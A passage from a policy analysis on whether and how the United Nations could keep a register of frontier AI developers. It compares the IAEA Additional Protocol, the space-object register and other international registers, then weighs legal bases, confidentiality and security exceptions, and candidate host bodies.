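The agency checks declarations selectively, because the Protocol forbids it to verify them "mechanistically or systematically". If an entry looks incomplete or inconsistent, the agency normally asks the state to explain first, and may then request access with at least 24 hours' notice. At a research site with no nuclear material, inspectors can look around, take environmental samples and examine certain records. The state may restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still resolve their question. If the state cannot provide access at all, it must try to satisfy them by other means.

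By 30 June 2025 the Protocol was in force for 144 states but not yet for 47 others with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia have joined since, and the total has never been higher. It includes the five nuclear-armed powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, but they could each choose which of the Protocol's measures to accept, while other states had to accept all of them. The countries with the most to declare about AI might well ask for the same choice.

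After a state joins, the agency checks it for undeclared nuclear material and activities. If satisfied that there are none, it draws the "broader conclusion" that everything nuclear in the country is peaceful. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the latest totals as 75 states with that conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. Many of the 63 joined recently and have few nuclear activities, so their status does not make them suspects. But a professional inspectorate with 29 years of experience has not yet been able to reach that conclusion for almost half of these states, and a UN office with a list of AI companies could offer much less assurance.

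The Protocol has twice helped to reveal hidden work. In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about a fifth of a gram of uranium four years earlier. The government said it had learned of the experiments while preparing its first declaration. If so, having to file led the government to question its own laboratories, which seems the most realistic way for a declaration to reveal anything new.

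In the other case, Iran, the declarations revealed nothing. In 2019 and 2020, while Iran was provisionally applying the Protocol, inspectors took samples at three undeclared sites and found particles of processed uranium. Israeli intelligence had already publicly pointed to one of the sites. The inspectors needed a lead, a right to ask for access, and a material that leaves traces for years. *U.S. Statement* (2025) still listed questions about the three sites in September 2025.

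Inspectors can also lose access. The IAEA (2026) reports that its inspections in Iran stopped after Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites there in June 2025. For that year, the agency could not draw a conclusion even about some of the material that Iran had declared.

### Satellites and their private owners

The UN has kept a register of objects launched into space since 1962. It began as a voluntary list to help a UN committee discuss space law. The Registration Convention, a treaty in force since 1976, requires the states that join it to keep a national registry and send the UN a few facts about every object: the launching state, a name or number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the general function. The register's purpose is to identify which state bears responsibility and liability for an object, according to *United Nations Register of Objects Launched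 into Outer Space*, a page by the UN's space office (UNOOSA).

Governments, not the companies themselves, register private satellites with the UN, because space law makes a state responsible for what its companies do in orbit. SpaceX, for example, gives the details of its Starlink satellites to the US government, which passes them to the UN. This is the nearest precedent for a frontier AI developer filing through a national contact point.

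About 85 per cent of all objects launched into orbit or beyond are on the UN register of space objects. States registered a record 2,636 objects in 2025, according to UNOOSA (2026), and the submissions being processed in February 2026 included some from Russia, Ukraine, the United States and China. These governments disagree about much else, but registering a satellite takes little effort and gives them a clear claim to control it. The record total partly reflects the number of satellites that companies now launch, so it doesn't prove that states have become more diligent.

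The UN does not check the entries, but others track objects in space independently. The American military publishes a catalogue of the objects it tracks, amateur astronomers add some that it leaves out, and few launches go unnoticed. UNOOSA can give a coverage figure of 85 per cent only because it has an independent estimate of how many objects exist. Its online index marks the unregistered ones, though an overhaul of the office's website had taken the index offline in early 2026. The biological declarations have no comparable outside count, so the support unit knows how many states filed but not how many laboratories those states left out.

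The entries contain less information about what a satellite is for than about who owns it. The United States has long used a stock phrase about practical uses of space technology that could describe either a weather satellite or a spy satellite. Russian entries often state only that a satellite carries out tasks for the Ministry of Defence. "Trains general-purpose language models", in Pellworm's entry, could become a similar stock phrase.

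### Gene-editing trials

The World Health Organization opened a registry of human genome editing in 2019, the year after He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. It gathers entries from existing clinical trial registries, where researchers describe a study, its purpose and who is responsible. The WHO can neither require anyone to register nor stop a trial that looks dangerous.

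He Jiankui entered his gene-editing trial in a Chinese registry on 8 November 2018, before the news broke but long after the pregnancy began, which was too late to give any warning. Clinical researchers have a reason to register in time, because leading medical journals have refused since 2005 to publish trials that were not registered before the first patient enrolled. This incentive would do little for a register of frontier AI, because a company that keeps its methods secret does not need to publish in a journal.

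| Register | Who files, and what | Legal duty? | Who checks? | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional arms, 1991 | Governments: yearly imports and exports of major weapons | No | Nobody, though readers can compare buyers' and sellers' reports | 175 states at least once; about 120 a year at the peak, roughly half that recently |
| Biological declarations, 1987 | Governments: high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories and other facts | No, a political commitment | Nobody | Record of 113 states, about 60 per cent of parties |
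| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Governments: nuclear research, sites, exports and plans | Yes, once a state has joined | IAEA inspectors, selectively | 144 states in mid-2025, the peak so far apart from two later additions |
| Space objects, 1962 | Governments and intergovernmental bodies: launching state, orbit and general function | Yes, for parties since 1976 | Outside observers, not the UN | About 85 per cent of objects; record 2,636 registered in 2025 |
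| Human genome editing, 2019 | Researchers, through trial registries | Not to the WHO | The WHO does not inspect trials | Counted in trials, not states |

### Why states report

A legal duty to report seems to matter less than one might expect. The Arms Trade Treaty, which entered into force in 2014, covers much the same deliveries as the UN arms register but obliges its parties to report by 31 May each year. By 27 August 2026, 61 per cent of the 115 states with a report due for 2025 had submitted it (Nijs, 2026, *Status of Reporting*). The rate is almost the same for the biological declarations, which no treaty requires.

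The comparison slightly understates the treaty's reporting rate, because late reports keep arriving. The rate for 2021 later rose from 62 to 72 per cent. Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), a statement by a coalition that campaigns for the treaty, puts the rate for 2024 at 68 per cent when its analysts stopped counting. Once late reports are included, the binding treaty does somewhat better than the voluntary declarations. It also does better than the arms register, although states that ratify a treaty on arms transfers were probably more willing to report in the first place.

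The Arms Trade Treaty offers better evidence about capacity. Its secretariat attributes part of the reporting shortfall to newer members that have no established system for controlling arms. Of the 61 states that have been required to report since the first year, 83 per cent did so for 2024. All members have the same duty to report, so much of the difference between older and newer members must come from experience, a working national office and the greater enthusiasm of the states that joined first.

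An easier form probably helps a little when officials are willing to report, but it does not make ministers interested. The biological declarations moved to a new electronic platform in 2024 and have since had a record year, though participation was already rising, so the platform does not explain the whole increase. UNOOSA has been interviewing governments about how they register satellites as part of *The Registration Project*, which Britain funds, and produced guidance materials in 2025. Ease of reporting did not keep states in the arms register, which lost about half its annual reporters even though a state with nothing to declare has very little to fill in.

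Reciprocity is weak in most of these registers. A state that sends no biological declaration can still read those of the other parties, so it loses no access by not filing. Governments do respond to one another's filings, but China's response in the arms register was to leave. An AI register could withhold confidential information, such as telephone numbers and computing capacity, from governments that had not filed their own. None of the four UN registers has tried this, and it would conflict with the aim of letting any government reach a developer in an emergency.

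Checking is the best-supported of these explanations, if it includes checks by outsiders. Other governments would notice an unregistered satellite, and most satellites are registered. IAEA inspectors can follow up a nuclear declaration, and states with the Protocol in force have to file each year. Nobody would notice a laboratory missing from a biological declaration, and both participation and accuracy have been in doubt. But states also have a legal interest in registering satellites, and a large agency supports the nuclear system. There are too few cases to separate the effect of checking from the effects of these other factors.

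Registers also tend to go out of date after the first filing. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty must submit an initial report on their laws and controls, and update it when these change. Nijs counted 94 initial reports and only eight updates in more than ten years. Some of those laws may have stayed the same, but it is unlikely that so few changed. Contact details in an AI register, such as a telephone number for Pellworm's head of security, would go out of date much faster than arms export laws.

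### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments holding the original texts of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a party. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and presented itself as a civilian producer of vaccines and other medicines.

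Other governments had reason to be suspicious well before the first declarations. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States doubted this, but the Convention gave it no right to inspect the site.

The Soviet Union took part in the annual declarations when they began in 1987. Its filings appear to have named some of the institutes involved and described their work as peaceful or defensive. A register's keeper could have confirmed that such an institute existed, was at the stated address and did microbiology, but no one could have detected from a list that its stated purpose was false.

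The programme came to light mainly through personal accounts. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what the network did. British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991 and left unconvinced by the explanations they heard. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Russia declared it on the form for past activities. The declaration system had been running for five years by then, but it recorded the programme only after a defector had exposed it.

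Declarations by themselves did not expose a government determined to hide something. They may have helped afterwards, because a defector's account is more damaging to a government that has already signed a false statement. In a national system, a false statement could also matter in court. New York, for instance, could pursue a company for a false filing even if it could not prove what the company's model had done.

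The Soviet case is an extreme comparison for a private AI company. The Soviet state controlled the press, foreign travel and the careers of everyone in the institutes. A laboratory in California or London would find a secret of that size much harder to keep, because its employees change jobs, talk to journalists and post on the internet. A military AI programme would be closer to Biopreparat. So would a company whose government had agreed to help hide it, since that government would also write the declaration.

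### Where AI differs

The four UN registers rely on governments that already know most of the facts. A company usually needs its government's permission before it exports a missile, handles enriched uranium or launches a satellite, so the official who fills in the UN's form can copy from a licence. Pellworm needs no such permission to train a model in most countries. Its government would first have to pass a law requiring developers to file, as New York has done, or ask them to file voluntarily. A UN register that licensed nobody could therefore still depend on fairly strong national rules. The space register, which seems to demand little at the UN level, has depended on such rules for decades.

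Liability rules for satellites and AI also differ. A state may have to pay if its company's satellite falls on another country's territory, so it has a reason to know who owns each satellite. No treaty makes a state pay for damage done by its companies' AI agents, so the American government had no comparable obligation after the Medicare intrusion.

An annual cycle is also slow for frontier AI. If Pellworm opened on 2 January 2026, the first declaration to mention it under the biological timetable would cover 2026 and be due on 15 April 2027, more than 15 months later. By then, Pellworm could have finished its 104-day training run and three more of the same length. A slow register works better for satellites, because most stay in roughly the same orbit, under the same owner, for years.

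The forms change even more slowly than the entries, and the biological ones date from 2011. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, the Convention's members have been discussing reforms since 2023, with 15 days set aside each year, but disputes over procedure stopped them from adopting a substantive report in 2025. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes how the draft was still being revised when the ninth session closed in August 2026. Over much the same period, training compute became a weaker guide to what a model can do. If every member had to agree to change an AI register's threshold, the threshold would probably be out of date most of the time.

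The physical evidence is thin as well. Uranium clings to a wall for decades, a rocket launch is visible from space, and a maximum-containment laboratory needs special air filters and airlocks. Frontier AI has large data centres, which outsiders can find, but most of the other work happens at ordinary desks. The finished product is easy to move. If each of the 400 billion parameters in Pellworm's model takes up two bytes, the whole model comes to

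(4 × 10¹¹) × 2 bytes = 800 gigabytes,

which fits on a portable drive that costs less than a hotel room. An inspector who visited the rented data centre a month after training ended would find the same chips working for another customer. The provider's records would then be the best evidence left, and they may be in another country.

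## What legal basis could a UN register have?

No UN body can order a private AI laboratory to register. International law mainly governs relations between states, and Chesterman (2021) points out in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that it rarely regulates matters inside them without their consent. Even the Security Council's sanctions lists, which name individual companies, rely on governments for enforcement. A bank freezes a listed company's account because the law of the bank's own country requires it.

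Pellworm's duty to register would likewise come from a law of its own country. If Pellworm did not register, only that country's government could fine it. If the government ignored the UN, Pellworm might never hear of the register.

The UN Charter offers five routes to a register, listed roughly from the weakest institution to the strongest. Only the Security Council could bind every member at once.

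| Route | Charter articles | Whom it could bind | How it is adopted | How long a comparable one took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List compiled by the Secretariat | 97, 98, 100 | Nobody outside the UN | Decision of the Secretary-General, or a request from a UN body | Nearly four years, for a list of companies involved in Israeli settlements |
| General Assembly resolution | 10, 17, 18, 22 | UN staff; states are only invited | Majority of members voting, or two-thirds on important questions | Under 17 months from resolution to first reports, for the arms register |
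| Security Council decision | 25, 27, 39, 41 | All 193 members | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Seven months, for Resolution 1540 |
| Framework convention or protocol | 13, and the law of treaties | States that ratify | Negotiation, then ratification country by country | 39 months from mandate to entry into force, for the climate convention |
| New specialised agency | 57, 59, 63 | States that join | A founding treaty and an agreement with the UN | Under four years, for the IAEA |

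### Lists and resolutions

The Secretariat could copy public lists such as New York's without asking any government to file. The Charter makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrative officer and lets other UN bodies give him or her further tasks. It is arguable whether the Secretariat would need a request from one of those bodies to compile public facts, but the General Assembly controls the budget and could end the work by refusing to fund it.

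The UN's experience with a list of companies was not encouraging. In March 2016 the Human Rights Council asked the UN's human rights office for a database of businesses involved in Israeli settlements. The office contacted companies before naming them, and published 112 names in February 2020. The list had no direct legal consequences, but it was fiercely contested because an entry amounted to an accusation. An entry in an AI register need not imply wrongdoing, though some companies would take it that way. A company listed by mistake could not easily sue, because a 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from lawsuits. The register would therefore need a procedure for correcting errors.

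A General Assembly resolution could add declarations from governments. The Assembly can only recommend action to states on a matter like this, but it can instruct UN staff. In December 1991 it told the Secretary-General to set up the arms register and called on states to submit their figures, with the first reports due by the end of April 1993. A resolution on AI could similarly adopt a standard form and ask each state to name a contact point. It could also invite companies to file directly if their governments did nothing, which would help with a developer like Brackwater Systems, whose details New York holds but cannot publish.

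### The Security Council

The Security Council has much greater powers. It can decide that something threatens peace and then order measures short of force, and all UN members must carry out its decisions. In April 2004 it used these powers to adopt Resolution 1540, which was meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It required every state to pass laws against trafficking in these weapons and to control related materials, whether or not the state had signed the treaties on them. President George W. Bush had asked for the resolution seven months earlier.

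A Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could oblige every state to make its frontier developers identify themselves. Resolution 1540 is a less useful model for getting their names to the UN. In it, the Council "decided" that states must pass laws but only "called upon" them to report what they had done, which lawyers usually read as a request. A resolution on AI would have to "decide" that states must also report the names.

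The Council would also have to determine that there is a threat to the peace. This was easy to do for terrorists with nerve gas, but it would be hard to say that Pellworm threatens the peace by training a language model. Even in 2004, India and Pakistan objected to the Council legislating for the whole world. Chesterman thinks an AI emergency could justify action by the Council, so this route seems more likely to be available after a disaster than before one. The Council could then act very quickly, as it did when it adopted its main counter-terrorism resolution 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

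China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a Security Council resolution, and two of them are home to most frontier developers. In September 2025, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, complained of the "increasing" and "cynical" use of vetoes (Ada Derana, *Singapore urges UN to curb Security Council vetoes*, 2025). Singapore had told the Council that month that harnessing AI for peace ultimately required both the Council and the General Assembly (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

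### Treaties and agencies

A treaty avoids the veto but binds only the states that ratify it. A common form is the framework convention, which sets general aims, establishes regular meetings and a secretariat, and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The General Assembly opened negotiations on the climate convention in December 1990, and the convention entered into force in March 1994. The Kyoto Protocol, its first protocol with binding limits on emissions, was agreed in 1997 but did not enter into force until 2005.

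The Kyiv Protocol of 2003, part of a convention on public access to environmental information, is devoted entirely to registers. It requires each party to keep a public national register in which factories above certain thresholds report what they release into air, water and soil. The protocol took more than six years to enter into force. A similar protocol on AI could leave the registers with governments and have a UN office link them.

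The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by requiring governments to collect declarations from private chemical plants and send them to an international organisation. For plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals, the declaration mostly covers the plant's name, owner, address, main activities and a broad production range. Drafters could adapt much of this for Pellworm without including the convention's inspections. The convention opened for signature in January 1993, after more than a decade of negotiation, and entered into force in April 1997.

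Governments can agree treaties faster after an accident. They agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986, and it came into force a month later.

A treaty on frontier AI would need a threshold that its members could change quickly. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found suggested thresholds for international oversight ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Pellworm's run would be above all of them. One proposal would have the parties review the threshold at least once a year, and two other researchers suggested reviewing it as often as every couple of months. No parliament could ratify amendments that often, so the figure should go in an annex that the parties can change by vote. Under the Montreal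 Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, a two-thirds vote that meets some further conditions can tighten limits for every party.

A register treaty could also require longer notice of withdrawal than a treaty that limited training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months for a treaty that limits training. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would want to be free to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. A country that only keeps a register has given up nothing that a rival could exploit in four months, so a year's notice would be reasonable. Omitting the withdrawal clause would be unwise, because the general law of treaties would then allow a state to leave only in limited circumstances, and governments might hesitate to join.

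A specialised agency, such as the World Health Organization, is an independent organisation with its own founding treaty, members and budget, linked to the UN by an agreement. The IAEA, the usual model for AI, reports to the UN but is technically not a specialised agency. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute entered into force in July 1957. An agency's members could agree to file declarations, but keeping a list of a few dozen developers would not justify founding one unless governments also wanted it to test models or set standards.

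Chesterman describes the trade-off behind all these choices: "Stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members." For the space register, states dealt with this by starting with a voluntary list under a General Assembly resolution and adding a treaty about 15 years later. The same order seems the most practical for AI, although 15 years would be far too long to wait for a treaty.

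### Singapore's idea of a framework convention

On 26 September 2026 Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that governments must "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reported this as a proposal, but Balakrishnan's wording was more tentative. At the Asia Society in New York he had asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?", and mentioned the treaties on climate and the law of the sea as examples, according to *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (IANS, 2026).

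Balakrishnan thought it was too late to halt AI development. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and perhaps a new institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union. He suggested countries could start with scientific cooperation even if they disagreed about the rest, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. They could develop a shared understanding of what AI systems can do, make their tests comparable, and find ways to report serious incidents quickly across borders.

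A register would fit best with incident reporting. The convention itself could require each party to name a contact point and list its frontier developers, with an emergency number for each. A later protocol could add staff numbers and computing capacity. Members of the climate convention similarly agreed to report their emissions years before any of them accepted binding limits.

The list could also support a rule that Chesterman proposed in 2021, under which states would prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that cannot be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer. He considered registers of AI systems unworkable at scale because they might have to include every computer program. A register of developers would avoid that problem, but it would not show which developer's system had caused an incident.

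Other governments made similar calls that week. Garekar reported that President Erdoğan of Turkey asked for a common international legal framework. More than 20 countries and the EU, led by Finland and Norway, signed a declaration in favour of binding international oversight of frontier models. Singapore joined them. Such a declaration creates no treaty obligations, and UN treaties usually begin with a General Assembly resolution that opens negotiations. Governments could discuss the idea at the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. If a convention then took as long as the climate convention, Pellworm would have time for 11 training runs between the opening of negotiations and the treaty's entry into force.

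### Does the right to life already require a register?

Some lawyers argue that states have a duty to act even without a new treaty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, an article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) derive this duty from the right to life. They concede that human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but argue that it requires states to protect people from threats that companies create. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that this protection includes "continuous supervision".

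Nobody can show that AI is likely to cause human extinction, so the argument also needs a rule for uncertain dangers. Druzin and colleagues use the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. They point out that the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to dangerous activities such as waste tips and reservoirs. They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered what rising seas might do to Torres Strait islanders in 10 to 15 years.

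These cases give the argument less support than they seem to. The Committee considered the threat to the islanders' lives but found no violation of the right to life. It found that Australia had violated other rights. The best-known European case about a waste tip followed a methane explosion in Istanbul that killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities of that danger. Extinction from AI has no comparable history, and no court would exist afterwards to hear a case.

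Druzin and colleagues acknowledge much of the legal authority against their position. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Some scholars think the principle applies only to the environment. When the police fail to protect a particular person, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether they knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk", which would be very hard to show for extinction. Opponents of AI regulation also argue that AI's benefits are certain and the catastrophe is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a fair reply to the policy objection, but it does not resolve the legal question.

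The duty would also be hard to enforce against the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. Neither is subject to the European or Inter-American human rights courts, whose rulings help the argument most. China has never ratified the treaty that the Human Rights Committee monitors, and the United States has not accepted the Committee's power to hear complaints from individuals. Druzin and colleagues say the right to life binds every state as customary law, but nobody could easily test that theory against either government.

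If the duty exists, it gives a state a fairly good reason to keep a national register, because officials can hardly supervise developers they have not identified. The duty probably does not require a register, though, because human rights courts leave states considerable choice in how they protect life. A country with two well-known laboratories, for example, could supervise both without a formal list.

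A duty to share the register is harder to establish. The most relevant authority is a 2001 order in the *MOX Plant* case, in which Ireland tried to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea did not suspend the plant, but ordered the two governments to exchange information about its risks. The dispute was between neighbours, concerned one known site, and arose under a treaty that both had joined. A duty to send the names of all frontier developers to the UN would be much broader. The case would better support an obligation to tell a particular country, such as Australia, about a specific danger to it.

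The argument would also require much more of governments than a register. By the European Court's standard, regulation of a dangerous activity must cover its "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". Druzin and colleagues leave the form of AI regulation open, but suggest that states should not allow AI products on the market until their potential harms are fully understood. A government that wanted only a register would do better to rely on a resolution or a treaty.

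### Trade secrets, security and export controls

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property protects secret information if its secrecy makes it commercially valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Pellworm's legal name clearly fails this test, but its computing capacity might well pass. Governments can usually demand even information that meets the test, and the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets expressly allows laws that require this disclosure.

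Passing them on carries the greater legal risk. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government might owe a company compensation for disclosing trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. A registration law should therefore specify, before anyone files, which facts will be public and who will see the rest. Filing with the UN adds a further risk because the UN has legal immunity, so Pellworm could not readily sue if an official leaked its capacity. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a special commission handles confidentiality disputes, but the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. Companies might reasonably prefer to give their capacity figures only to their own governments.

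National-security exceptions are a bigger threat to a register, because governments often decide for themselves when to use them. Under the main treaty on trade in goods, a state need not supply information if "it considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. If a register treaty copied that wording, a government could claim that all frontier AI was a security matter and send no names. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has even wider exceptions. It excludes national defence, does not require its members to apply it to national-security activities, and exempts most research on systems not yet available for use. Pellworm has released nothing, so the research exemption alone could keep it off a register.

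Export controls should cause less trouble if the register's entries are short. These controls restrict the transfer of certain technical information as well as goods, and under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. That would matter for a UN office with staff from many countries, but a company's name, address and telephone number are not controlled technology. If companies filed through a national contact point, their government's export officials could also check each entry before it left the country, though they could hold it back.

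Chesterman recounts that states resisted an IAEA database of nuclear materials because it might reveal commercial information or make them responsible if terrorists used material from their country. The IAEA instead encourages each state to keep its own register. A treaty on AI could specify that listing a developer does not make its government liable for what the developer's systems do.

The Kyiv Protocol offers a good model for handling secrets. It allows governments to withhold information for reasons that include defence, public security and legitimate commercial interests, but requires them to interpret those reasons narrowly. When they withhold something, the register must show what type of information is missing and why. A register of developers could also bar governments from withholding the name, country or contact office of a private company above the threshold, and could make every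 other omission lapse after two years unless the government renewed it.

Suppose that Pellworm won a defence contract. Its public entry would stay the same, but in the part that only governments can see, the line for computing capacity might read "withheld by the government, national security, review due December 2028". Other governments would still know that the company existed and whom to call. A laboratory run entirely by an army is harder to accommodate, since even an entry with every line withheld would reveal that the laboratory existed. A treaty could probably obtain, at most, a standard sentence in each country's annual return saying that the return does not cover military programmes. Every government should have to include the sentence, so that it does not reveal which of them have such programmes.

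## Who would run it, and what would it cost?

A register of about 50 developers would need roughly eight staff and a little over $2 million a year. That is a small sum for the UN, but the organisation has just cut about 3,000 posts and was short of cash for much of 2026, so the register's host would probably have to find the money outside the regular budget.

### Five possible hosts

The existing role of the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) makes it the most suitable body to run the register. The United Nations describes it as the focal point for digital technology across the UN system. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* lists its five functions, which include advising senior UN officials and acting as a point of contact for governments and others. None covers collecting declarations, so the General Assembly would have to add that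 task by resolution.

ODET is short of people. In late 2024 the Secretary-General asked for 16 posts for it, ten of them new. ACABQ, the committee that vets UN spending, recommended rejecting all ten new posts in *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), and the Assembly's budget committee followed its advice. ACABQ also advised against $7,600 for utilities and maintenance in Geneva. The office that ODET replaced had 11 positions in November 2024, two of them vacant, and none of the job titles suggests an engineer.

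The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has plenty of engineers, though mostly in telecommunications. It also has the most relevant experience, because it keeps the world's master register of radio frequencies. Governments file the entries, including those for private satellite operators, and the ITU charges for processing satellite filings. It has its own budget, which would protect the register from cuts at UN headquarters. But companies can join the ITU as paying members, so some developers on the register might help to fund the agency running it. Chidambaram, who wanted the ITU among the agencies leading his proposed body, admitted in 2017 that technology companies were not on good terms with the ITU.

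National AI safety institutes have the best technical staff. The British technology department, DSIT, reports that its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. Ten members, including the United States and the EU, founded an international network of such institutes in 2024. The founders did not include China or most of the other countries that might one day need to contact a developer.

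The last option is a new agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed an "IAEA for AI" in 2023 and pointed out that only member states could create one, according to Organiser's *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023).

| Host | Present mandate | Technical staff | Independence | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODET | Coordinates digital policy across the UN | Few, if any | Reports to the Secretary-General | High: depends on yearly budget votes, and a new Secretary-General takes office in January 2027 |
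| Scientific Panel's secretariat | Supports the Panel's work | Drawn from ODET, ITU and UNESCO | The Panel's findings need no UN approval | High: the Assembly may reconsider the Panel in 2027 |
| ITU | Radio frequencies, telecommunications, technical standards | Many, mainly in telecommunications | Own budget and council, but companies can be members | Moderate: an American beat a Russian for its top post in 2022 |
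| New agency | Whatever its founding treaty allows | None at first | Depends on the treaty | Highest while states negotiate |
| Network of national institutes | Testing and research for their own governments | Over 100 in Britain alone | Each answers to its government | High: founded without China, and any government can close its institute |

### What the Scientific Panel may do

The Scientific Panel already reports on frontier AI, but if it ran a register, its terms would let it do little more than ask for information. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, the Panel's main task is an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also write shorter briefs on particular themes, and it updates the Assembly up to twice a year. Its remit excludes military AI.

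The Assembly appointed the 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. According to Minkara, their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and nobody who works for the UN can serve. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

The resolution neither authorises the Panel to collect data from companies nor forbids it. It calls for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and lets the Panel consult outside experts informally. The Panel could therefore write to Pellworm Labs to ask about its computing capacity, but Pellworm could ignore the letter. A standing register would go well beyond existing research, so the Assembly would have to widen the mandate. It could do so in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Panel.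 It may also decide then whether the Panel continues.

The Panel also has little staff of its own. According to the UN's *FAQ*, ODET coordinates its secretariat, which includes people from the ITU and UNESCO and gives logistical, administrative and other support. The resolution tells the Secretary-General to provide this support "within existing resources", and invites donations if they are made public.

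Even with more staff, the Panel would be a poor choice to run the register. Its value depends on scientists being free to criticise developers, and disputes with companies over their entries would be a distraction at best. The Panel would do better to use the register, and could suggest experts to advise on the threshold.

Hosting the register elsewhere in the UN would not avoid politics. The Inquirer reported that when the Assembly appointed the Panel, the American representative complained that the selection was not transparent and said "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

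### One central body or several?

*Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, by Ryan Nabil, argued against a global AI agency. Nabil directs technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank. The essay grew out of a letter to the UN's technology envoy. An October 2023 version, *Global AI Governance and the UN*, set out questions for the UN's new advisory body on AI.

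Nabil mainly argues that AI causes different problems in different fields. Autonomous weapons are an arms control problem, facial recognition is a human rights problem, and poor countries' lack of computing power is a development problem. The UN already has bodies for each of these fields, so he proposes that they start their own AI programmes, with the ITU doing more on technical standards. Like other critics of the nuclear comparison, he points out that AI is largely digital, and adds that private companies play a far larger part in AI than in nuclear technology.

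He also thinks governments agree much less about the long-term dangers of AI than about nuclear proliferation. He cites as evidence the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in October 2023. It was narrow and non-binding, yet five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight others, including China, abstained.

The case for a central body also starts from scattered responsibilities. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argued that many UN bodies touch on AI but none covers it comprehensively. It also found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries were party to all of them. This is a good argument for hosting the register at the UN rather than in the network of institutes, but a weaker one for creating a new agency. The advisory body recommended a light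 AI office in the UN Secretariat and raised an international agency only as a question for reflection.

Academic proposals tend to borrow from several institutions. Llerena (2024), then a research fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, drew on existing international systems for the parts of a global safety regime for high-risk AI. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, thought that no existing institution could simply be copied. They wanted the UN to build agreement on norms and leave technical regulation until it had more capacity, because most of the expertise is in a few American companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects some fragmentation whatever the UN does, because the United States, the EU and China regulate technology on different principles.

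Nabil's objection is persuasive against an agency that would handle everything from weapons to jobs. It hardly applies to a register of developers, which would have one narrow task and would not require governments to agree on which risks matter. He opposed an agency "without a specific mandate", suggested that the UN could be an information hub for developing countries, and conceded that some problems might eventually need a new institution. His reasoning therefore supports giving the register to an existing body.

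ODET seems the best of these for the first few years, provided it borrows technical staff from the national institutes. The ITU would be better if governments later made filing compulsory and the register needed a stable income.

### A working organisation

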